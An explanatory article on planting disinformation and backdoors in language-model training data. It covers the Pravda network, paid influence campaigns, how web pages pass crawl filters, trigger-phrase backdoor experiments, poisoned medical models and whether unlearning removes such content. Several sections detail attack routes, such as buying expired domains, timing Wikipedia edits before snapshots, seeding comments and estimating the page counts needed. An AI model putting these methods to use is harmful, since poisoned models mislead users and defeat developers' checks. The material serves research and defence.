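# Planting disinformation in AI training data, and whether later training can remove it

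## How a language model takes in outside text, and what counts as removing it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and nearly all the information in its output comes from text that people wrote. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means putting text into a training set to change how the trained model behaves. A government or influence operation that succeeds at this can spread its claims to people who never visit its websites.

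*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published by the American Sunlight Project on 26 February 2025, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with propaganda so that the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and language models pick it up. The Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, was studying the Pravda network, a large set of automated pro-Kremlin websites. Its researchers noticed that people could barely use the sites, and judged that the most likely audience was these crawlers. They offered LLM grooming as one of three possible motives, which could all hold at once. The others were to saturate the web and to have people meet the same story in several places. They also called the network "not necessarily effective". Later writers made stronger claims. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, describes the network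 as "measurably contaminating major Western LLMs".

Researchers disagree about whether disinformation has compromised AI training data and whether anyone could reverse it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that only a full retrain can remove it from a model. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues questioned four chatbots and found little evidence of grooming. They attributed the few references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because DFRLab examined a web archive and a model without search access, while Alyukov and colleagues examined chatbots connected to search engines. A page can reach an answer through training or through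 search, and the two work quite differently.

### From web page to answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the developer runs real documents through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more probable. Written out, training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible over all the documents:

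loss(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gave it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so a document that falsely states that Texas is smaller than California changes the weights to make that statement more probable, and accurate documents change them to make it less probable.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of how documents get into training data because its developers published every stage of the process, which few developers do. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes between proprietary models, open-weight models (anyone can download the weights, but not necessarily the training data) and the rare models whose makers release everything. For most well-known chatbots, nobody outside the company can check whether a given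 article was in the training set.

The first step is a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and saves them. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes an archive of such pages about once a month, and its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developers started with 104 of these archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages, non-English pages and pages of unsuitable length, leaving 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the developers favoured pages with high scores, repeating the best ones up to seven times.

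None of these steps checks whether a page is true, so they can keep a well-written false article and discard a badly written accurate one. Deduplication does weaken one easy tactic, posting near-identical copies of an article on many sites, because it reduces the copies to a single document. Developers can also filter by viewpoint. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter against Russian state propaganda, which its developers justify partly by citing LLM grooming.

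Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage. Olmo's pretraining mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia. The developers followed it with "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, including Reddit threads that a language model had rewritten as quiz questions. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

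Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it gets pairs of answers to the same question, one rated better than the other, and training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Olmo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does this directly from the pairs. They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well, for instance on problems with a checkable solution.

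Retrieval happens later still, when a user asks a question, and it does not change the weights. The chatbot runs a web search, adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and writes its answer from both.

The easiest way for an outsider to plant text in training data is through the web crawl. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that pretraining sets are too large for anyone to verify, whereas companies often check their post-training data by hand. Forum posts can also enter through midtraining, as the Reddit threads did. Post-training data may be vulnerable too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate that group, though researchers have studied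 the practicality of this less. A web page can also affect a chatbot's answers without any training if the chatbot retrieves it. Developers can slant answers too, through the examples and ratings they choose in post-training. This is not planted content, but a user of the finished chatbot may be unable to tell the difference.

### Backdoors, planted beliefs and slant

One of the three kinds of planted content is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Souly and colleagues built one by adding 250 documents to the pretraining data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. Models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights) produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

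A planted belief needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject can get the false answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on planted dialogues and then asked it whether Texas has a larger area than California. The model answered no and gave invented figures for both states.

Slant is a consistent bias across many answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media articles in web data, found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. If a model learned about Crimea mostly from one side's outlets, its answers on the peninsula's history, sanctions and the war might all favor that side without containing a false statement. This is more plausible in languages where state media make up a large share of web data. In Uyghur, the same study found, they make up as much as 17.8%.

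Evidence about one kind need not hold for another. No clean document bears on what should follow a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else in the training set, whereas a false claim about Texas competes with every accurate page on the subject. That probably makes backdoors the easiest of the three to plant, and it means that a document count from a backdoor experiment is weak evidence about propaganda. DFRLab does not make this distinction when it cites the 250-document result as showing how little it takes to compromise a model's answers. In that experiment, Souly and colleagues measured gibberish after a trigger, not how many articles would make a model repeat a false story about Ukraine.

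Data processing also affects some kinds of poison more than others. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, presumably because rewriting is meant to preserve a page's claims. Later training also removes some kinds of poison and not others. Zhang and colleagues used pretraining data that was 0.1% poison, then applied SFT and DPO. The planted beliefs still had a measurable effect, as did a gibberish backdoor and one that made the model reveal its prompt. A backdoor meant to switch off safety training did not persist, so results for one backdoor may not hold for another.

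Triggered behavior, planted beliefs and slant also call for different tests. Without its trigger, the gibberish-poisoned model of Zhang and colleagues was indistinguishable from a clean one on their measure, so ordinary questions would not have exposed it. A planted belief shows up when someone asks about it. To find slant, a researcher has to compare many answers and have some idea of what unslanted ones would look like, which is itself a matter of political argument.

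### Text in the weights and text found by search

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and for training. A site owner can allow one and block the other, and OpenAI says its search may take about 24 hours to adjust. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A propagandist won't block either crawler, but a developer can block the propagandist's domain from its own search results, and DFRLab names this as the way to deal with poisoned retrieval.

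Each training document slightly changes a great many of the model's weights, and other documents change the same weights, so a page is not stored in one place where an engineer could later delete it. If a site goes offline, a model that has already trained on its pages stays the same until someone changes the model.

A model's weights also reflect only text from before its knowledge cutoff. DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a cutoff of December 2023. Most of the Pravda network's articles are newer than that, so the test could not show how much of them a model absorbs. A chatbot with search can cite articles published after its model's cutoff, including ones from the same day.

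The term "LLM grooming" is used for both routes, training data and retrieval, which has made the debate less clear. Danet distinguishes a narrow sense, the contamination of training data before a model's release, from a broad sense that also includes retrieval and malicious prompts. A link to a Pravda site in a chatbot's answer shows that the search found the site, but it gives no information about the model's weights.

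The surest way to remove documents from a model's weights is to train the model again without them. Training Olmo's 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and its developers estimate that the whole run, including post-training, cost $2.75 million. That model is small by commercial standards, so developers have good reason to look for a cheaper correction. Whether one works depends on what they count as removal.

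### Three standards of removal

Later sections hold each method against three standards:

1. The model stops saying the thing. Asked the questions that used to bring out the claim, it answers correctly or declines to answer.
2. Nobody can easily get the model to say it again, whether by rewording the question, switching language or training it a little further.
3. The model behaves like one trained without the documents.

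The last has a formal definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only work aimed at this goal should go by the name of machine unlearning. Let D be the training set and F the forget set, the exact documents to remove. Write Θ′ for the model after unlearning, and Θ_R for a model trained from scratch on everything in D except F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the comparison has to be between the distributions of models that each procedure could produce, written 𝓛. Unlearning succeeds approximately if

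Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and some small tolerance τ. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be the same, which Yoon and colleagues call rarely attainable for large models. The distance can compare the weights themselves or the models' answers to a set of prompts.

Much of the work called unlearning is meant only to stop a model from repeating information, rather than to remove it. A developer can do this by training the model to reply "I don't know", lowering the probability of certain sentences, overwriting one answer with another, or filtering the output without changing the weights. Yoon and colleagues collect results in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrase, a question in another language or a small amount of further fine-tuning. In some cases it came back after quantization, the routine practice of storing weights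 at lower precision to save memory, so a company could undo its own correction unintentionally.

Comparison with a retrained model is the most demanding test and the least practical. It requires a list of the documents, which the victim of a covert campaign may not have, and a second model, which at commercial scale costs about as much as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. It is practical for researchers working with small models, and it can detect influence that question-and-answer tests miss. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that learned mathematics from solutions used without permission. After "unlearning", it may fail on those exact problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. Similarly, a model could stop repeating any sentence from the planted articles but keep their slant.

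The standards can also conflict in the other direction, because a retrained model may still make a false claim that appears in documents outside the forget set. This is almost certain for some of the Pravda network's stories. The American Sunlight Project found that the network only reposts material from Telegram channels and outlets such as RT and TASS. Even if a developer perfectly removed the influence of every Pravda page, the RT articles the network copied would still be in the training set.

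## How planted text gets from the web into a training set

Before a model can train on a planted page, someone has to publish it, a crawler has to save it, software has to extract its text, and the developer's filters have to let it through. Most of what researchers know about real campaigns concerns publishing and crawling. The best estimate for the whole route comes from a simulation by Graf and colleagues that used reader comments.

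### The Pravda network

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) first brought the network to public attention. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign online interference, found 193 websites on shared infrastructure. Of these, 147 covered Russian and Ukrainian towns, mostly with harmless local news, and the oldest dated from 2013. Another 41, created after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, addressed Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five, which had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names, began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries, including France, Germany and the United States. These five grew into what researchers now call the Pravda network.

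Software copies the sites' material from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions, and translates it, sometimes poorly. In one French article copied from the news agency TASS, the software translated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, Crimea, played a major part in building and running the sites, according to the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024). Archived pages carry the company's logo and an e-mail address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, who had earlier worked for a firm under the Russian-backed government of Crimea. Website forensics in DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) also led to TigerWeb, so the company's role is well established. The Russian state's role is plausible but unproven. VIGINUM could not identify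 TigerWeb's client. It found technical similarities with Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but treated a connection only as a hypothesis.

Within weeks of being exposed, the network had expanded across the European Union, as fact-checkers reported in EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). By early 2025 the American Sunlight Project had counted 97 distinct sites, including new ones for countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East and one each for NATO and Emmanuel Macron.

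The most commonly cited figure for its output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project extrapolated this figure from a small sample taken in January and early February 2025. Its researchers picked ten sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213 per site up to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is rough because a single Serbian-language site accounted for more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably also low. The site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. Pulse Z reports figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, with a later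 peak of 23,000 a day.

All these figures count every article, including duplicates. For example, the American Sunlight Project found identical pages on the sites for North Korea and Syria. Developers remove duplicates before training, so the number of distinct texts matters more, and it must be much smaller.

One reason to think the network is aimed at machines is that few people use it. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function and often fail to scroll properly. The American Sunlight Project contrasts this with RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whose polished site shows that Russian propagandists will spend money to attract human readers when they want them. The Project also cites the network's search engine optimisation (work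 to make pages rank higher in search results) and its launch a few months after ChatGPT's.

This evidence is suggestive, but a failed attempt to reach people would look much the same. The timing is even weaker evidence, because TigerWeb was mass-producing news sites long before chatbots became popular. It registered 25 on one day in December 2013 and 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. VIGINUM saw the same automation and search optimisation in 2023 and explained them as ways to reach a wide audience, without mentioning AI. In its tests, the French site ranked first on Google for some narrow searches about current events. The evidence also doesn't show whether the target is training data or search. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, are confident that the network targets chatbots, but they describe the target as the data that chatbots retrieve.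 It is reasonable to conclude that the operators want software to pick up their pages, but whether they had training sets in mind remains a guess.

Planted text can also reach a training set through Wikipedia. VIGINUM noticed that a user had added two Pravda articles as sources to a new French Wikipedia article about the Red Sea in December 2023. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in several language editions, most of them to an early site about Crimea. A link alone adds no propaganda to a training set, but if an editor also takes a claim from the linked page, the claim becomes part of an encyclopedia that developers like to train on, and blocking the Pravda sites will not keep it out.

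### Campaigns in US foreign-agent filings

Researchers have to infer the Pravda network's purpose, but one Israeli campaign's purpose is stated in writing. This is because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department.

The contractor is Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign until that summer. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the firm's first contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025. In the contract, Parscale agreed to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports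 that the firm and its subcontractors have since set up at least 11 websites that publish favourable information about Israel. Most get a few hundred visitors a month.

The payments grew quickly. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, from Havas, an advertising group working for Israel. Each is labelled "Digital Advertising", and Clock Tower X described the work as part of a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The filing does not mention GPT or chatbots. The Quincy Institute puts the contract at $46.5 million, but the records do not show how much of that pays for websites meant for AI systems and how much for ordinary advertisements.

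There is less evidence that the campaign works than that it exists. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but would not provide data, and a contractor has an interest in claiming success. The news outlet Drop Site analyzed chatbot queries and training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis concluded that the campaign was having an effect. However, chatbot queries and training data are evidence of different things, and the posts began in October 2025, so they can only have affected the weights of models trained on text from then on. A second contractor for Israel, Piro, appears to focus on search. It runs the synthetic think tank described in 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, and an April 2026 invoice lists the project's development cost as $900,000.

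Unlike the Pravda network, the agents behind these campaigns must file copies of the material they distribute. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 such filings by Clock Tower X between 29 May and 2 August 2026 alone. A developer who wanted to filter these articles out, or make a model unlearn them later, could start from those copies. With a covert campaign, investigators have to find and list the articles themselves.

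### What Common Crawl saved and what a model could recite

DFRLab's April 2026 audit examined whether Common Crawl had saved propaganda pages and whether a model had trained on them. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap, a machine-readable list of pages that helps crawlers find them. Sites that want visitors from Google also commonly use sitemaps, so having one doesn't show whether the site is aimed at AI models or people.

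Even if a single monthly release of 2.2 billion pages contained all 40,000 articles, they would make up about one page in 55,000. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, with a greater effect in languages with less training data. That could happen on a subject that few other pages cover, but the audit did not measure how much competing text exists on these matters or how many of the 40,000 pages a developer's filters would keep.

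The researchers tested what a model had learned by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

Besides Pravda and RT, they tested two influence operations, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge. Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign that France exposed in June 2023, and one of its sites is called Reliable Russian News. The campaign has some connection with Pravda, since VIGINUM found 304 of its automated accounts on X sharing six links to Pravda pages. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites distribute Chinese state media under other names.

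| Material | In Common Crawl | Could Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English-language site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Not testable, as most of it is newer than the model |
| RT article of January 2023 on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Saved without their text | No |
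| Chinese state television press release, also carried by Glassbridge sites | Saved with its text | Yes, almost word for word |

The RT article repeats a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Llama's reproduction of it is strong evidence that the text was in the training set, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same article by chance. DFRLab thinks the model probably memorised the article because it was archived repeatedly. Copies on other websites could also have contributed, and the test cannot distinguish their effect from that of the archived copies. The test also does not show how the model would answer if someone asked whether the laboratories exist, since the training set may also have contained many refutations of the article.

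The negative result for Doppelgänger is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee presence in a training set, and concludes that the campaign has made little progress with language models. The first point is true, since Meta filters its data, but the test does not prove it. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data word for word, mostly text that appeared in it many times. The Doppelgänger pages may not have been in Llama's training data, or Llama may have been trained on each of them once and learned something from them without being able to reproduce their text.

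Glassbridge failed because its pages arrive as nearly empty files, and a script then loads the article in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves the file as the server sends it and does not run scripts, so it stored the pages without their articles. The press releases on the same sites are ordinary text, and Llama reproduced one of them, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word. But that release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends announcements to many outlets, so Llama may well have learned it somewhere other than a Glassbridge site.

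DFRLab cautions that Llama 3.1 was already about two generations old at the time of the audit, and that no completion test can reconstruct a training set. The audit does show that text from Russian and Chinese state media got into at least one major model, and that Common Crawl now contains a good deal of Pravda material. It does not show how much of that material gets through a developer's filters.

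### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Research on the filters came late because the first demonstrations of this kind of attack bypassed them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in how people assembled and shared datasets.

One attack exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses, a common format for large collections of captioned images. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was made. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can replace the images that the dataset's makers checked. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection.

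The other attack targeted Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but many developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia that Wikimedia, its parent organisation, takes on a predictable schedule. If someone makes a false edit shortly before the snapshot reaches a page, the snapshot keeps the false version even after volunteers correct the page. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took other precautions.

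The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six added integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a short fingerprint of each file, and a user's software rejects any download that does not match. The checks also reject files that have changed harmlessly, such as resized images. The researchers also informed Wikimedia of the problem. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying its pages in random order or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

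Integrity checks reveal only whether a file has changed since someone listed it. A Pravda article was already propaganda when the crawler first saved it, so its fingerprint will always match. Common Crawl also distributes the saved pages rather than a list of addresses, so buying an expired domain does not alter its old releases. Graf and colleagues add that these attacks concern a small part of language models' training data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. The researchers wanted to know whether an outsider could plant text in the rest of the web, and how much of it would survive the processing.

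### From a reader comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler will visit. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training set is then a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

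P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages on which an outsider could leave a comment. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

P(captured) is the chance that the planted comment remains after software converts the saved page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. The researchers measured this without posting anything on real websites by replacing existing comments in saved pages with their own. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time.

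P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Multiplied together, these give 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The full calculation is

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

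The filters remove most pages, whether or not they contain a planted comment. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted ones. Having a language model repeatedly revise the planted text, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve its chances of passing. This makes sense because the filters judge whole documents. A comment of about 38 words hardly changes the score of a long article, so whether it passes depends mostly on the rest of the page. The Pravda network, by contrast, can publish on its own sites without anyone's permission, but a developer can exclude all of them with one blocklist entry.

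In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get that many into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, and attempts on the rest would fail immediately. Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible for automated posting.

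That estimate may be too favorable to the attacker. The 3.4% counts every page with detectable comments, including those that require an account to comment. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they survived processing equally well, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to roughly 820,000. Spam protection and moderators would raise the number further, but a simulation on saved pages cannot measure their effect. The estimate also relies on a single developer's filters. The balance may differ in other languages, since an attacker needs less text to dominate a subject in a language with little text online.

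Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the corpus. This comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the archive. Wikipedia's share is about 6.5 million of the 9.7 billion documents that remained after Olmo's developers removed duplicates. To plant that many comments, an attacker would have to try nearly five billion pages, more than twice as many as a monthly Common Crawl release contains. The 0.13% figure therefore measures how much of the web is open to strangers, and a realistic campaign would reach only a tiny part of it.

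Advertisements, which also let strangers put text on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for planting text in training data. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders because, as with Glassbridge's articles, a script adds the content only when a browser opens the page. Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one. About three quarters of the slots then held an advertisement, but the crawler could not read its text because it was in a separate embedded document, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than advertisers' text.

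A comment that passes the filters may still be rewritten, since some developers paraphrase their training text. To measure the effect of this step, Graf and colleagues took documents with planted text that had passed every filter and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. When the planted text was a harmful answer with a trigger phrase, the answer survived 70% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%.

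The rewriting model has to keep a paragraph's meaning, including any false claim. A trigger phrase usually has nothing to do with the rest of the text, so the model drops it as noise. With rewriting included, an attacker who wanted 250 documents that still make the claim would have to try about 285,000 pages instead of 190,000.

Rewriting could even help a campaign like Pravda's. Its machine-translated articles contain mistakes, such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries, that a good paraphrase would probably correct. A developer who checks the quality of pages after rewriting them may then be judging a fluent, encyclopedic version of the same propaganda.

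## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Planted text changes a model only if there is enough of it. A larger corpus dilutes the attack if the effect depends on the poison rate, the share of training tokens that comes from planted documents. If the effect depends on the number of planted documents instead, a larger corpus gives no protection and gives the attacker more places to put them. Researchers have found evidence for both, partly because they planted different things.

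### The 250-document experiment

Most earlier experiments fixed the poisoned share of the training data, often at 0.1%. Souly and colleagues suspected that this made large models look safer than they are, since 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than anyone could plausibly plant. They instead fixed the number of poisoned documents while increasing the size of the models and their training data.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount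 of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor described earlier. To measure it, the researchers had each model continue ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, which meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work.

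The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the poisoned share of the training data was more than twenty times smaller.

The researchers then tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training a half-finished 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of models. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

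Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. It can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor worked about as well when the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were trained on four times as much clean text.

### Why a trigger needs so few documents

A more likely explanation is that, as noted earlier, clean text hardly competes with a backdoor. Suppose k training documents continue a certain passage with a false statement and m documents continue it with a true one. If p is the probability that the model gives to the false statement, these documents contribute

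− k log p − m log(1 − p)

to the training loss. This is smallest when p = k / (k + m), so the best the model can do is to match the share of documents that make the false statement. For a trigger phrase that appears only in poisoned documents, m is zero and the best p is 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. For a false claim about Texas, m is the number of accurate pages, and it grows with the corpus.

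This is a simplification. Training changes the weights a little at a time, so k has to be large enough for the model to learn the pattern, which is presumably why 100 documents failed. Clean text also affects a backdoor, because all documents change the same weights. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

Still, almost no other training text competed with the 250 documents, so their number is a poor guide to how much text propaganda would need, although DFRLab uses it that way. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

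The experiment's models trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model trained on well over 150. A fixed number of planted documents may still be enough at that ratio, but Souly and colleagues did not test it.

For some kinds of damage the share clearly does matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when random corruption replaces part of its training data. If ε is the poison rate, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately follows a power law:

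Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

Here C and a depend on the model and on how far its training has progressed. An attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore have to plant more text for a larger corpus.

Planted text can teach a model to produce output that the text itself does not contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) optimised training text so that a model learned secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training set. Less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and the model's benchmark scores did not fall. They proposed the method as a way for the owners of a dataset to prove that someone had trained on it. The result also means that a developer cannot rule out a backdoor by searching the training data for the unwanted output. Propaganda is easier to find this way, because an article meant to spread a claim normally has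 to state it.

### False medical claims

Medical misinformation is closer to propaganda, because it needs no trigger and has to compete with accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues altered copies of The Pile, a popular training dataset, and trained models on them. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

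The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models made more false statements about the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The researchers then lowered the amount of planted text to find out how little would still have an effect. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong with the same share of tokens replaced, but a clean model also gets some medical questions wrong, so the modest increase is a better measure of the poison's effect. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the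 prompts were adversarial, so an ordinary patient's questions might produce a different number.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried, so a developer who checked only those scores would see nothing wrong. Such benchmarks consist largely of exam questions with fixed answers. Few of these questions touch any one planted claim, and a model can choose the right option on an exam but still write something harmful in a free answer.

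The researchers simulated the attack on The Pile, so NYU Langone, the hospital system where the work was done, is misleading when it describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". For Llama 2, they only estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. That price doesn't include getting the articles into Meta's training data.

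The estimate is 20 times the 2,000 articles in the experiment because Llama 2's corpus is 20 times larger. This assumes that the effect depends on the planted articles' share of the corpus. If it depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would also be enough for Llama 2. The experiment does not show which assumption is right.

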